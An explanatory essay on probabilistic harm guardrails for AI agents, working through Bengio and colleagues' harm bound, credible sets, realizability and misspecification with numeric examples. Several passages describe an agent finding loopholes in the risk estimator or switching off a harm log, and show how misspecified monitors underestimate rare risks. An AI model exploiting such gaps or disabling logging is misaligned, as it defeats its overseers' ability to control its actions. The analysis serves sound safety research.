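# Can a Probabilistic Guardrail's Harm Estimates Be Trusted When Its World Model Is Wrong?

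## What a probabilistic guardrail is, and how its model can be wrong

A probabilistic guardrail is a monitor for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools. Before the agent acts (deletes a file, sends a payment, steers a robot), the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Yoshua Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* contrasts this evaluation of each action in its actual situation with safety tests before release, which check only a sample of special cases. The guardrail bases its estimates on a model of the world learned from data. Such a model is rarely exactly right, so the usefulness of the approach depends on whether people can rely on the estimates when the model is wrong.

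The idea grew out of "shielding" in reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield that computes the chance that each possible move leads to a safety violation and blocks the moves that are too risky. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for quantitative guarantees for AI in general, built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks one against the other. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (Bengio, February 2024) proposes considering every plausible hypothesis about the world and rejecting an action if any of them predicts major harm.

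### One action through the guardrail

Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers proposes to delete an old backup. The guardrail receives the action and its context (what is on the servers and what the agent has done so far). Its world model is a weighted set of theories, each of which is a candidate description of the world that assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. A real guardrail would need a great many theories, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. According to theory A, the backups are redundant, and deleting one causes harm 0.1% of the time. According to theory B, some backups are the only copy of something important, and deleting one causes harm 20% of the time.

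The weights come from Bayes' rule. Each theory starts with a prior weight, its plausibility before any data. The rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability that the theory assigned to the data that then arrived, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The rescaled weights are the posterior. For a theory τ and data D:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) / (the sum of the same product over all theories)

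Say theories A and B start at 50% each, and the agent has already deleted sixteen backups without harm. The probability of that record is 0.999¹⁶, about 98%, under A and 0.8¹⁶, about 2.8%, under B. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the weights are 97.2% for A and 2.8% for B. The guardrail averages the two harm probabilities with these weights and gets 0.65%. Since this is below the threshold, C, of 1%, it allows the deletion.

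After only ten harmless deletions, B's weight would still have been 10% and the estimate 2%, so the guardrail would have vetoed. If a harmful deletion followed the sixteenth harmless one, B's weight would jump to 85% and the estimate to 17%.

Averaging is only one way to combine the theories. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the average, known as the posterior predictive, with more cautious rules that use a pessimistic theory's estimate if that theory has enough weight. If theory B's 2.8% is enough, the harm estimate is B's 20%, and the backup stays.

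Designs also differ in what they do with the estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) ties the decision to the risk people are willing to tolerate, which suggests a fixed C. But a fixed C of 1% permits no action when the agent's safest option carries a 5% risk. Jansen and colleagues therefore made the limit relative. At a setting of 0.5, their shield allows any action with at most twice the lowest available risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a fixed limit but falls back on the near-safest actions when none meets it. Probabilistic logic shields, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes, have no veto. They multiply the agent's inclination towards each action by the probability that the action is safe. An agent equally inclined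 towards an action that is 99% safe and one that is 70% safe would still take the riskier one 41% of the time, so these are guardrails only in a loose sense. A fixed threshold is the simplest case and the one to keep in mind from here on.

One more quantity is needed, a measure of how far a theory lies from the truth. The true theory is the process that in fact generates the data. If an event truly has probability p and a theory assigns it q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

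KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (Shlens, 2014) explains it as the log-likelihood that a theory loses, on average, with each observation. If A is true, B loses 0.22 per deletion, or about 3.5 over sixteen deletions, which cuts the odds on B by a factor of about 32. The harmless run above cut them by a factor of 35. The divergence is not symmetric. If B is true, A loses 0.88 per deletion, four times as much, because harm is so unlikely under A. If a theory assigns probability zero to something that can happen, its divergence from the truth is infinite, a case that the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) covers by convention. Bayes' rule eliminates such a theory the first time the thing happens.

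When the true theory is not among the candidates, some candidate usually still has the smallest divergence from it. That candidate is the best-fitting theory, but it can be a poor approximation of the true one.

### A guardrail that learns the wrong lesson from the right data

For example, an agent might have a log of 10,000 actions, 1% of which belong to a rare kind that causes harm 30% of the time. The rest never cause harm. The guardrail has many theories, each of which assumes a single harm rate for all actions, such as 0.1%, 0.3% or 2%. The log contains 30 harms, so nearly all the posterior weight ends up on theories with rates close to 0.3%.

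| Kind of action | Logged | Harms | True harm rate | Estimate | Decision at C = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,900 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% | admit |
| Rare | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.3% | admit |
| All | 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% | 0.3% | admit |

The guardrail admits every action, and its estimate for the rare kind is too low by a factor of 100. Changing the threshold C does not help, because every action gets the same 0.3% estimate and the guardrail must either admit the whole log or veto all of it. A guardrail whose theories allowed a different harm rate for each of the two kinds could have vetoed the 100 rare actions, admitted the other 9,900 and prevented all 30 harms.

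The example is artificial, but its proportions are plausible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model, Claude, did the sorting, and irreversible actions are not necessarily harmful. Still, a guardrail for such agents would face a small share of consequential actions among many routine ones, and Anthropic warns that its averages can hide the riskiest deployments.

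### Three things to ask of a harm estimate

By one common standard, calibration, the guardrail in the example is perfect. Estimates are calibrated if they match frequencies, so 1% of the actions given a 1% chance of harm should cause harm. The guardrail gave 10,000 actions a 0.3% chance of harm, and 0.3% of them caused harm.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe degrees of calibration for medical risk models. The loosest, calibration in the mean, requires only that the average estimate equal the overall rate. Moderate calibration requires a match at each level of estimated risk, so that among patients given a 10% risk, 10 in 100 have the condition. The guardrail meets this standard too, but only because it always issues the same number. Strong calibration requires a match for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues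 call utopian.

Estimates that are right on average are still useful, especially when a threshold turns them into decisions. Two British models of heart-disease risk ranked patients about equally well, but one overestimated the risk. At the usual cut-off of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other would select 206. A guardrail that overestimated harm in the same way would veto far too many actions.

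A stricter test requires the estimates to be right for each kind of action. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with lending. A bank can assign every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying. The estimates are then perfectly calibrated over the group, but members who would have repaid get no loan. In the running example, the same averaging makes the dangerous actions look safer than they are. The paper proposes multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a list fixed beforehand. The groups may overlap, and the list can be very rich, but it cannot contain every conceivable group, since that would require perfect predictions from a limited sample. Multicalibration therefore protects only against errors on the kinds of action that the list can pick out.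 If nothing in the list separates the rare kind from the common ones, the guardrail passes this test too.

The most natural requirement for a guardrail is that its estimate never be too low. The estimate is then a valid upper bound on the true probability of harm for every action, so any action allowed under a 1% threshold carries a risk of at most 1%. This requirement is stricter than being right for each kind. If the rare kind consisted of two halves, one harmful 10% of the time and the other 50%, an estimate of 30% would be right for the kind as a whole but much too low for the second half. However, the requirement still allows overestimates, so a guardrail that always outputs 100% meets it but is useless. The harm bound of Bengio and colleagues is a guarantee against underestimates, and their 2024 paper lists the control of overcaution among its open problems.

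### Four ways for the estimate to go wrong

An estimate can be wrong because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations and actions the guardrail learned from and those it now judges. In the running example, 0.3% is right on average only as long as the rare kind stays at 1% of what the agent proposes. In one of many medical examples, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease, built on 5,677 patients from 18 centres, whose estimates were too high and too extreme for patients in Innsbruck. The problem may be worse with agents. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so engineers should assume a shift. Bengio adds that the agent may learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator, which would shift its proposals towards actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

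The data can also record harm incorrectly. If the company in the example noticed only 10 of its 30 harms, the guardrail would estimate a rate of 0.1%, and a longer log kept in the same way would only increase its confidence in that figure. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, analyse this with two theories that differ only in that one predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when harm is recorded. While the recording works, both theories predict the same observations, so their relative weights stay as the prior set them. Once the recording fails, the data shift weight to the theory about records, which is the wrong one for judging safety.

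The posterior may be only an approximation. Nobody can run Bayes' rule exactly over a vast set of theories, so the proposal is to train a neural network to approximate the result. Bengio sorts the network's possible errors by how dangerous they are. Further training and safety margins can address slightly inaccurate weights. Spurious theories that the network wrongly counts as plausible mostly make the guardrail too cautious. Missing theories are the serious danger. If the network missed theory B, it would put the risk of deleting a backup at 0.1% with full confidence, and sampling from it would not reveal the gap because it would hardly ever produce theory B. In principle, more computing power shrinks all of these errors.

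The remaining source of error is misspecification, which means that no candidate theory is true. More computing power doesn't fix this. In the running example, the log is accurate, the mix of actions has not changed, and the posterior can be computed to any precision. The estimate for the rare kind of action is still off by a factor of 100, because no theory in the set allows two kinds of action to differ in how likely they are to cause harm.

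The current form of Bengio's proposal separates these last two errors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) says that the posterior can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior, while the network's approximation of it is limited by computing power. The paper's safety argument is relative to the posterior. It treats whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards as a separate question "not settled by our theorems".

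The 2024 harm bound assumes realizability, meaning that the true theory is among the candidates and has a positive prior weight. This rules out misspecification by assumption. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the Bengio paper, objects that nobody can check this condition independently. Verifying that some candidate describes the world correctly, in all the detail that bears on harm, would mean verifying that the world model is adequate, which was the original safety problem. The objection seems right for an agent operating on the internet, but it has less force for a warehouse robot, whose designers might manage to write down nearly everything that matters.

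## The harm bound when one candidate theory is true

Suppose that realizability holds, so that one of the guardrail's theories is exactly true, but nobody knows which one. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but a majority vote on whether an action is dangerous gives the wrong answer if that member is in the minority. It is safer to adopt the highest harm probability that any member predicts, because the true probability is one of the predictions and cannot exceed the highest. However, a single alarmist can then block every action, so the rule also needs a criterion for who sits on the committee.

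The paper gives one harm bound for independent data and another for data of any kind. In the proofs below, (R) marks each step that uses realizability.

### Independent data

Observations are independent and identically distributed if each comes from the same distribution regardless of the earlier ones, like repeated rolls of one die. In this setting, a theory is a single distribution over observations. The paper assumes a finite or countable list of distinct theories, with a positive prior weight on the true one (R).

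Under these conditions, the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1 as data accumulate (Proposition 3.1). This happens because each observation raises the log odds of the true theory against a rival, on average, by the rival's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true theory. The average is over data from the true theory, and the odds are defined only if that theory is a candidate (R).

An infinite list can contain rivals arbitrarily close to the truth, so the paper relies on a theorem that J. L. Doob published in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) explains that the posterior may fail to converge on the true theory if that theory belongs to an exceptional set, but the whole set must have zero prior weight. A theory with positive prior weight therefore cannot belong to such a set (R).

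The harm bound follows in two lines. Write h(τ) for the probability of harm from the proposed action under theory τ, and τ* for the true theory. The guardrail looks for the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. Call it τ̃, the cautious theory. Once the true theory has the largest posterior weight:

P(τ* | D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) × h(τ̃), because no theory outweighs the true one (R)

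P(τ̃ | D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) × h(τ*), because τ̃ has the largest product on a list that includes τ* (R)

Dividing both ends by P(τ* | D) leaves h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*). The cautious theory's harm probability is at least the true one (Proposition 3.3).

The proposition's weakness is that it guarantees the bound only after some unspecified number of observations, N. The bound always holds from then on, but N depends on the particular data observed, and nothing in the data shows whether N has passed.

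The backup example from the previous section shows what can go wrong before then. A deletion has a 0.1% risk of harm under theory A and a 20% risk under theory B, and the theories start with equal weights. After sixteen harmless deletions, B still has the larger product of weight and risk (0.028 × 0.2 against 0.972 × 0.001), so the estimate is 20%. At the 24th harmless deletion, A's product overtakes B's, and the estimate drops from 20% to 0.1% in one step. If B is true, a run of 24 harmless deletions has a probability of about 0.5%, and after such a run the guardrail would start allowing actions with a 20% risk. This would not violate the proposition, since later data would correct the mistake.

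N is usually small with only two theories, but it can be very large with many. If a rival theory's divergence from the truth is 0.001 per observation and its prior is 100 times that of the true theory, it takes about 4,600 observations on average for the two to become equally probable. Bengio and colleagues note that convergence rates are available under extra assumptions about the theories, but the proposition does not make those assumptions.

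### Why the true theory keeps some of its weight

Unlike rolls of one die, the entries in a working agent's log depend on what came before. The agent changes its behaviour as it learns, its earlier actions change the situations it meets later, and the guardrail's vetoes keep the outcomes of blocked actions out of the log. The second half of the paper therefore defines a theory as a distribution over entire sequences of observations, and each of its predictions may depend on all earlier observations.

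Here the true theory may not end up with all the weight, because another theory that makes the same predictions from some point on keeps its share forever. But the true theory is unlikely to lose much of its weight, and that is enough for the harm bound to hold.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight, W = 1 / P(τ* | data so far). If the prior is 1%, W starts at 100, and it rises whenever the true theory loses weight. Lemma 4.1 states that W is a supermartingale, meaning that it never rises on average.

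Let p*(z) be the probability that the true theory assigns to the next observation z, given the history. Let m(z) be the average of all the theories' probabilities for z, weighted by the current posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's weight by p*(z)/m(z), so it multiplies W by the inverse:

new W = W × m(z) / p*(z) (R)

To find the average of the new W, weight each possible z by how often it occurs. Since the true theory generates the data, that frequency is p*(z) (R):

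average of new W = Σ p*(z) × W × m(z) / p*(z) = W × Σ m(z) ≤ W

The two copies of p*(z) cancel. What remains is a sum of probabilities, which is at most 1. (It is less than 1 if some theory gives weight to an observation that is impossible under the true one.)

Suppose A is true in the backup example. A's weight starts at 50%, so W starts at 2. A harmless deletion lowers W to about 1.80, while a harmful one raises it to 201. Harmless deletions occur 99.9% of the time, as A predicts, so the average value of W after a deletion is 0.999 × 1.80 + 0.001 × 201, which is again 2. A harmful deletion sharply reduces A's weight, but only 0.1% of deletions are harmful when A is true.

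The whole argument rests on the cancellation, which works because one and the same theory sets the frequencies and makes the predictions. If something outside the list generated the data, the frequencies would match no candidate's predictions, and even the best-fitting theory could lose weight without limit. (The paper's own example of this is a posterior that never settles.)

The next step uses an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a nonnegative supermartingale starts at W₀, the probability that it ever reaches W₀/δ is at most δ. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes this as the sequential counterpart of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average. Markov's inequality would cover only a single moment fixed in advance, but a guardrail needs a bound that covers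 all moments at once, as Ville's does, because it makes a new decision before every action.

Bengio and colleagues explain the inequality using the example of a stock whose price never rises on average. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy a share, sell it if it reached that price, and make a profit on average, which contradicts the assumption that the price never rises on average.

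For the guardrail, W₀ is 1 divided by the true theory's prior, which must be positive for W₀ to be finite (R). Taking reciprocals in Ville's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior (Proposition 4.2). With a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this lower bound is 0.0005.

No general argument could raise this floor by much. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and its only rival has 99%. The true theory gives the first observation a 5% chance of being a 1, and the rival gives it a 100% chance. In 5% of runs the first observation is a 1, and the true theory's weight drops to 0.0505%. Because both theories model every later observation as a fair coin toss, the weight stays there however much data arrives.

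### The credible set and the bound

The floor gives a bound on harm. The true harm probability equals the true theory's product of posterior and harm probability, divided by its posterior. Replacing that posterior with the floor, and the true theory's product with the largest product on the list, can only increase the result (R). So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability is never more than the largest product divided by δ times the true theory's prior (Proposition 4.3). With the numbers above, the bound is 2,000 times the largest product. For it to fall below a veto threshold of 1%, every theory's product would have to stay below 0.000005. The bound is usually above 100%, which makes it uninformative.

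The stronger version uses only a subset of the theories, called the credible set. Theories are ranked by posterior weight, from highest to lowest, and a theory belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.

The true theory is in this set whenever its posterior weight is at least α, because the running total never exceeds 1. By the previous result, its weight stays at or above δ times its prior with probability at least 1 − δ. So if α is smaller than δ times the prior, the true theory stays in the credible set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ (Proposition 4.4) (R). As long as it is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true harm probability (Proposition 4.5) (R).

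With a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0005. Take α = 0.0004 and suppose that the posterior, at some point in the run, looks like this:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Running total | Weight needed | Harm probability | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 0.028% | 0.1% | yes |
| 2 | 29.9% | 99.9% | 0.04% | 0.4% | yes |
| 3 | 0.06% | 99.96% | 0.04% | 8% | yes |
| 4 | 0.03% | 99.99% | 0.04% | 60% | no |

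The bound is 8%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1% vetoes the action. It would have allowed the action if it had used the posterior average, which is about 0.2%. The weaker bound of Proposition 4.3 is 239%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%. If theory 4 is true and had a prior probability of 1%, its posterior probability has fallen below its floor of 0.05%, which happens in at most 5% of runs.

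This guarantee is much better than the one for independent data. It holds from the first observation, so there is no unknown N to wait for. It also holds for every possible action at once, because it depends only on whether the true theory is in the set. An agent that searched for an action whose risk the guardrail underestimates would not find one, even among actions unlike anything in the log, except in an unlucky run where the set leaves out the true theory.

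Even with this guarantee, harms can add up over a long run, because each admitted action may carry a risk of up to 1%. A thousand such actions could cause ten harms on average.

Choosing α is difficult because it requires an estimate of the prior weight of the unknown true theory. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, devised the credible set for an AI that imitates a human demonstrator and hands over to the demonstrator when its leading models disagree. They concede that they have no general guidance on estimating this prior. Overestimating it can weaken the guarantee or remove it entirely. At α = 0.0004, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 96% if the prior is 0.01, but only at least 60% if it is 0.001, and there is no guarantee if it is 0.0001.

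A broad set of theories makes this harder, because each theory tends to get a smaller prior. One prior that Cohen and colleagues consider halves a theory's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. A true theory 100 bits long would have a prior of around 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be smaller still. Almost any alarmist theory that fits the data would then be on the committee. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that an initial batch of data can help, since the posterior after that batch can serve as the prior for the rest of the run. If half of the theories confidently make the wrong prediction, one observation nearly doubles the true theory's weight. But if each rival makes its wrong prediction on a different observation, the true theory's weight grows very slowly.

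Comparing each candidate's posterior with its own prior avoids the need to guess the prior. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) do this in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, where they use the same supermartingale to estimate the contents of an urn. Applied to a guardrail with δ = 0.05, this method would keep every theory whose weight is at least a twentieth of its starting value. The true theory then stays in the set with 95% probability, whatever its prior (R).

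The drawback is that this set never drops implausible theories that fit the data. For example, under one possible theory, deleting backups is harmless until next January and disastrous afterwards. This theory fits this year's log perfectly, so its weight never falls relative to its prior, and from January on the guardrail would veto every deletion. Bengio and colleagues' credible set excludes such a theory if its prior is low enough. With either set, excluding more false theories increases the risk of excluding a true but improbable one, and realizability doesn't determine how to balance the two.

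### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small artificial problem. An agent repeatedly chooses one of the ten arms of a bandit, which works like a row of slot machines. Each arm has a known list of ten binary features, and a hidden list of ten binary values determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of such features it has, and each reward varies around that average. If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent wants high rewards, but high rewards also cause the harm, much as profit can conflict with safety.

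There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each is one theory. The guardrails start with equal weights on all of them, and the program that runs the experiment picks the true list at random from the same 1,024. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and it ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten arms. The paper compares four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several veto thresholds C:

- One uses the cautious theory of Proposition 3.3, although the data are not independent.
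- One uses the highest harm probability in the credible set, as in Proposition 4.5.
- One uses the posterior average.
- One "cheats" by using the true harm probability.

The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions at low thresholds but many at C = 0.1. The high threshold caused these explosions, since an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one explosion even when the guardrail's estimates are correct. The posterior average had no explosions at low thresholds. At higher thresholds, it had frequent explosions and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

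The results for the credible set depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, the set was large, and the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward, even at high thresholds. With α close to 1, the set shrank towards the single most probable theory, and the guardrail rarely intervened. The agent earned more at first, but at C = 0.1 explosions eventually became frequent enough to reduce its reward. At intermediate values of α, the credible set did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes worse on both explosions and reward and sometimes better on both. The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 behaved like a credible set with a low α.

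So the experiment offers little evidence that the more elaborate rule beats a simple average. But the setup favours the average, because the true list comes from the same distribution that the guardrails use as their prior. This makes the posterior average calibrated by construction. A real guardrail's prior won't match the true distribution this exactly, so extra caution may help more there.

In another test, the agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes with no vetoes and no explosions, while the researchers counted how often the credible set's estimate was at least the true harm probability. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theory requires, but the theory requires very little at those values. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theory guarantees nothing for any α above about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00005.

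Despite the high success rate, the estimate at large α was usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of 50%. The overestimates came from less dangerous arms, where they matter less. A developer who validated a guardrail by its overall rate of overestimation could therefore approve one that underestimates most of the serious risks.

### Harm and recorded harm

As long as the harm log works, no amount of data can distinguish the theory of actual harm from the theory of recorded harm. A guardrail that relied only on the most probable theory might therefore rely on the wrong one indefinitely.

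The credible set offers some protection because it can contain both theories. Bengio and colleagues show that both stay in the set as long as the recording has not failed, with a probability that approaches 1 as α approaches 0. Suppose the agent proposes to switch off the harm log. Under the theory of recorded harm, this is perfectly safe, because a log that is off records nothing. If tampering counts as harmful under the theory of actual harm, that theory gives the action a harm probability near 100%. The guardrail uses the higher figure and vetoes the action. In principle, this blocks the first act of tampering and therefore all later ones.

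The protection covers only failures that the theory of actual harm predicts, so it doesn't cover, for example, a log that stops working because a disk is full. Suppose that happens when the two theories have equal weights, and that deletions really cause harm 20% of the time. No harms appear in the log, so each deletion multiplies the odds on the theory of actual harm by 0.8. At α = 0.0004, that theory drops out of the credible set after 36 deletions. From then on the guardrail treats deletions as safe, and nothing in its data contradicts this.

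Realizability fails here even though one candidate, the theory of records, describes the observations exactly. The candidate that is right about harm is wrong about the data, so the lower bound on the true theory's weight no longer applies to it (R). A guarantee about harm therefore needs a single theory that is right about both the data and harm.

### What the authors leave open

The paper lists six open problems. The first is overcaution, which the bound does not limit. Some simple theories will predict harm from harmless actions however much data arrives. A theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives only a weak guarantee here. It puts a finite limit on the total squared gap between the true predictions and the lowest ones in the credible set, but at α = 0.0004 and a prior of 0.01, that limit is about 38 trillion. Since the gap on a single observation is at most 1, the theorem has no practical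 use until there have been about 38 trillion observations.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, an idea from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent in that paper plans for the worst case among its most probable world models and can hand a decision to the mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and rarely hands decisions over. Their proof also assumes that the true environment is among the candidate models.

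Two of the problems are computational: estimating the posterior, and finding the cautious theory quickly enough to judge each action before the agent takes it. The paper proposes trained neural networks for both. It adds that the credible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior, which makes the rule with the better guarantee less practical. In an online forum post introducing the paper by Bengio and colleagues, a co-author agreed that obtaining a Bayesian oracle, a system that can do this inference, is probably the hard part. The co-author also described the ambition as closer to "a safety case involving proofs" than to a formal proof of safety.

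Another problem is how to assign a probability to a harm described in ordinary language. The proposal is to learn a range of formal interpretations and treat the ambiguity as one more uncertainty. A second problem raised in the paper is how to correct for the errors of a learned estimator. The proof that no action can get past the guardrail applies to the exact credible set, not to a neural network's approximation of it. In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues address this second problem by arguing that training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose errors line up in a dangerous way.

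The remaining problem bears directly on realizability. A theory that explains all the data is too large to compute with, so the authors would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such bounds might remove the need for a prior that gives positive weight to one completely correct model, but the paper does not derive any. Cohen and colleagues, who call realizability infeasible in many contexts, offer only a conjecture. They write that if the best approximation among the candidates rarely produces a certain bad event, then plausibly their imitator rarely will either.

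## What the posterior learns when no candidate theory is true

Bayes' rule gives the candidate theories weights that sum to 1 even when every candidate is false, so the weights alone can't show that the true theory is missing. As data accumulate, the weight usually moves to the best-fitting candidate, the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true theory. That candidate can still be badly wrong about harm.

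### Convergence to the best-fitting theory

*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2015) traces the question back to a 1966 paper by R. H. Berk. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) sets out the simplest version of the answer, for a finite list of theories and independent, identically distributed data. If every theory has a finite divergence from the truth and a positive prior weight, and one theory has a smaller divergence than all the others, the posterior weight of that best-fitting theory tends to 1 as the data accumulate.

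This follows from the law of large numbers. Each observation shifts the log odds between two candidates, and the average shift is the difference between their divergences from the true theory. The true theory sets the frequencies of the observations, but it doesn't need to be a candidate.

In the running example, the log contains 10,000 actions and 30 harms, and every theory assumes a single harm rate for all actions. Compare the theory that the rate is 1% with the theory that it is 0.3%. Each harm favours the 1% theory by a factor of 0.01/0.003, or about 3.3. Each harmless action favours the 0.3% theory by a factor of 0.997/0.99, or about 1.007. Over the whole log, the odds on the 1% theory change by a factor of

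(0.01/0.003)³⁰ × (0.99/0.997)⁹⁹⁷⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

If the two theories start with equal weights, the 1% theory ends with about 10⁻¹⁵ of the weight of the 0.3% theory. A 30% theory, which would be right about the rare actions, ends with about 10⁻¹⁴⁷¹ of that weight. The guardrail is practically certain of a figure that is 100 times too low for the rare actions. Another 10,000 actions of the same kind would square both ratios and make it even more certain. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the influence of a bad prior fades as data accumulate, but that more data generally cannot cure misspecification.

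A single theory with an infinite divergence is not a problem, because Bayes' rule eliminates it. But if every candidate rules out something that then happens, all the weights fall to zero and can't be rescaled to sum to one.

Convergence requires more conditions when the set of theories is infinite. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove it under two main conditions: the prior must put enough weight on theories close to the best-fitting one, and the set of theories must not be too complex. Ramamoorthi and colleagues give examples in which the first condition is not enough by itself. The law of large numbers applies to each theory separately, so among infinitely many theories there may always be one that has fitted the data well by luck.

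Converging to a false theory is sometimes harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression model, which predicts an average outcome from some inputs, can learn the right averages even if it assumes the wrong distribution for the random errors. A guardrail's theories could likewise be wrong about many things and right about harm, but in the running example the false assumption is about harm itself.

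### Credible intervals that are too narrow

A guardrail could report an interval instead of a single estimate and veto an action if the upper end exceeds the threshold. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior weight, while a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated data sets. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the two kinds of interval agree under standard conditions when the model is right and there is plenty of data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that credible intervals are not valid confidence intervals when the model is wrong.

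Two variances explain why. Let V be the curvature of the expected log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameter value (with the sign changed to make it positive). Let D be the variance, from one observation to the next, of the slope of the log-likelihood at that value. With n observations, in the notation of *Variational bagging* (2025):

variance of the posterior ≈ V⁻¹ / n

variance of the estimate across repeated data sets ≈ V⁻¹ D V⁻¹ / n

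Statisticians call the second formula the sandwich covariance, because D sits between two copies of V⁻¹. The two formulas agree if the model is right, because D then equals V. The posterior from a wrong model still has the first variance, which depends on the model's assumption about how much the data vary.

For example, suppose a guardrail's theories treat harmful deletions as independent events with an unknown daily rate, so the number per day follows a Poisson distribution. In reality, a faulty script deletes ten files on one day in ten, and nothing happens on the other days. The average is one file per day, so the best-fitting rate is 1. A Poisson count with this average has a variance of 1, but the real variance is 0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9. In the formulas, V is 1 and D is 9.

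After 400 days, the posterior has a standard deviation of √(1/400) = 0.05, which gives a 95% credible interval about 0.2 wide. But the interval's centre varies between data sets with a standard deviation of √(9/400) = 0.15, so the interval contains the true rate only about half the time. A longer log doesn't help, because both standard deviations shrink at the same pace.

*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that credible sets from a wrong model can be overconfident or conservative, depending on the true distribution. For example, if a nightly job destroyed exactly one file every day, the count would never vary, and the Poisson interval would be much too wide.

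Correcting the interval's width would not be enough for a guardrail, because the interval describes uncertainty about the best-fitting rate. In the running example, the 95% interval of about 0.2% to 0.4% is a good confidence interval for the overall harm rate, but the harm rate for the rare actions is 30%.

### A posterior that never settles

The convergence result requires a single best-fitting theory. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen when two theories tie. The data are tosses of a fair coin. One theory gives heads a probability of p and the other gives it 1 − p, and each starts with half of the weight. (The true theory is on the list too, but its prior weight is zero, so no amount of data can raise it.)

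If p = 60%, each head multiplies the odds on the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The log odds are therefore ln 1.5 times the lead of heads over tails. With a fair coin, this lead is a random walk that is equally likely to go up or down at each step. It crosses every level in both directions infinitely often, so the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and in the other.

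More data make the swings larger, because the typical lead grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 is ordinary, and it gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one theory even though both are equally wrong.

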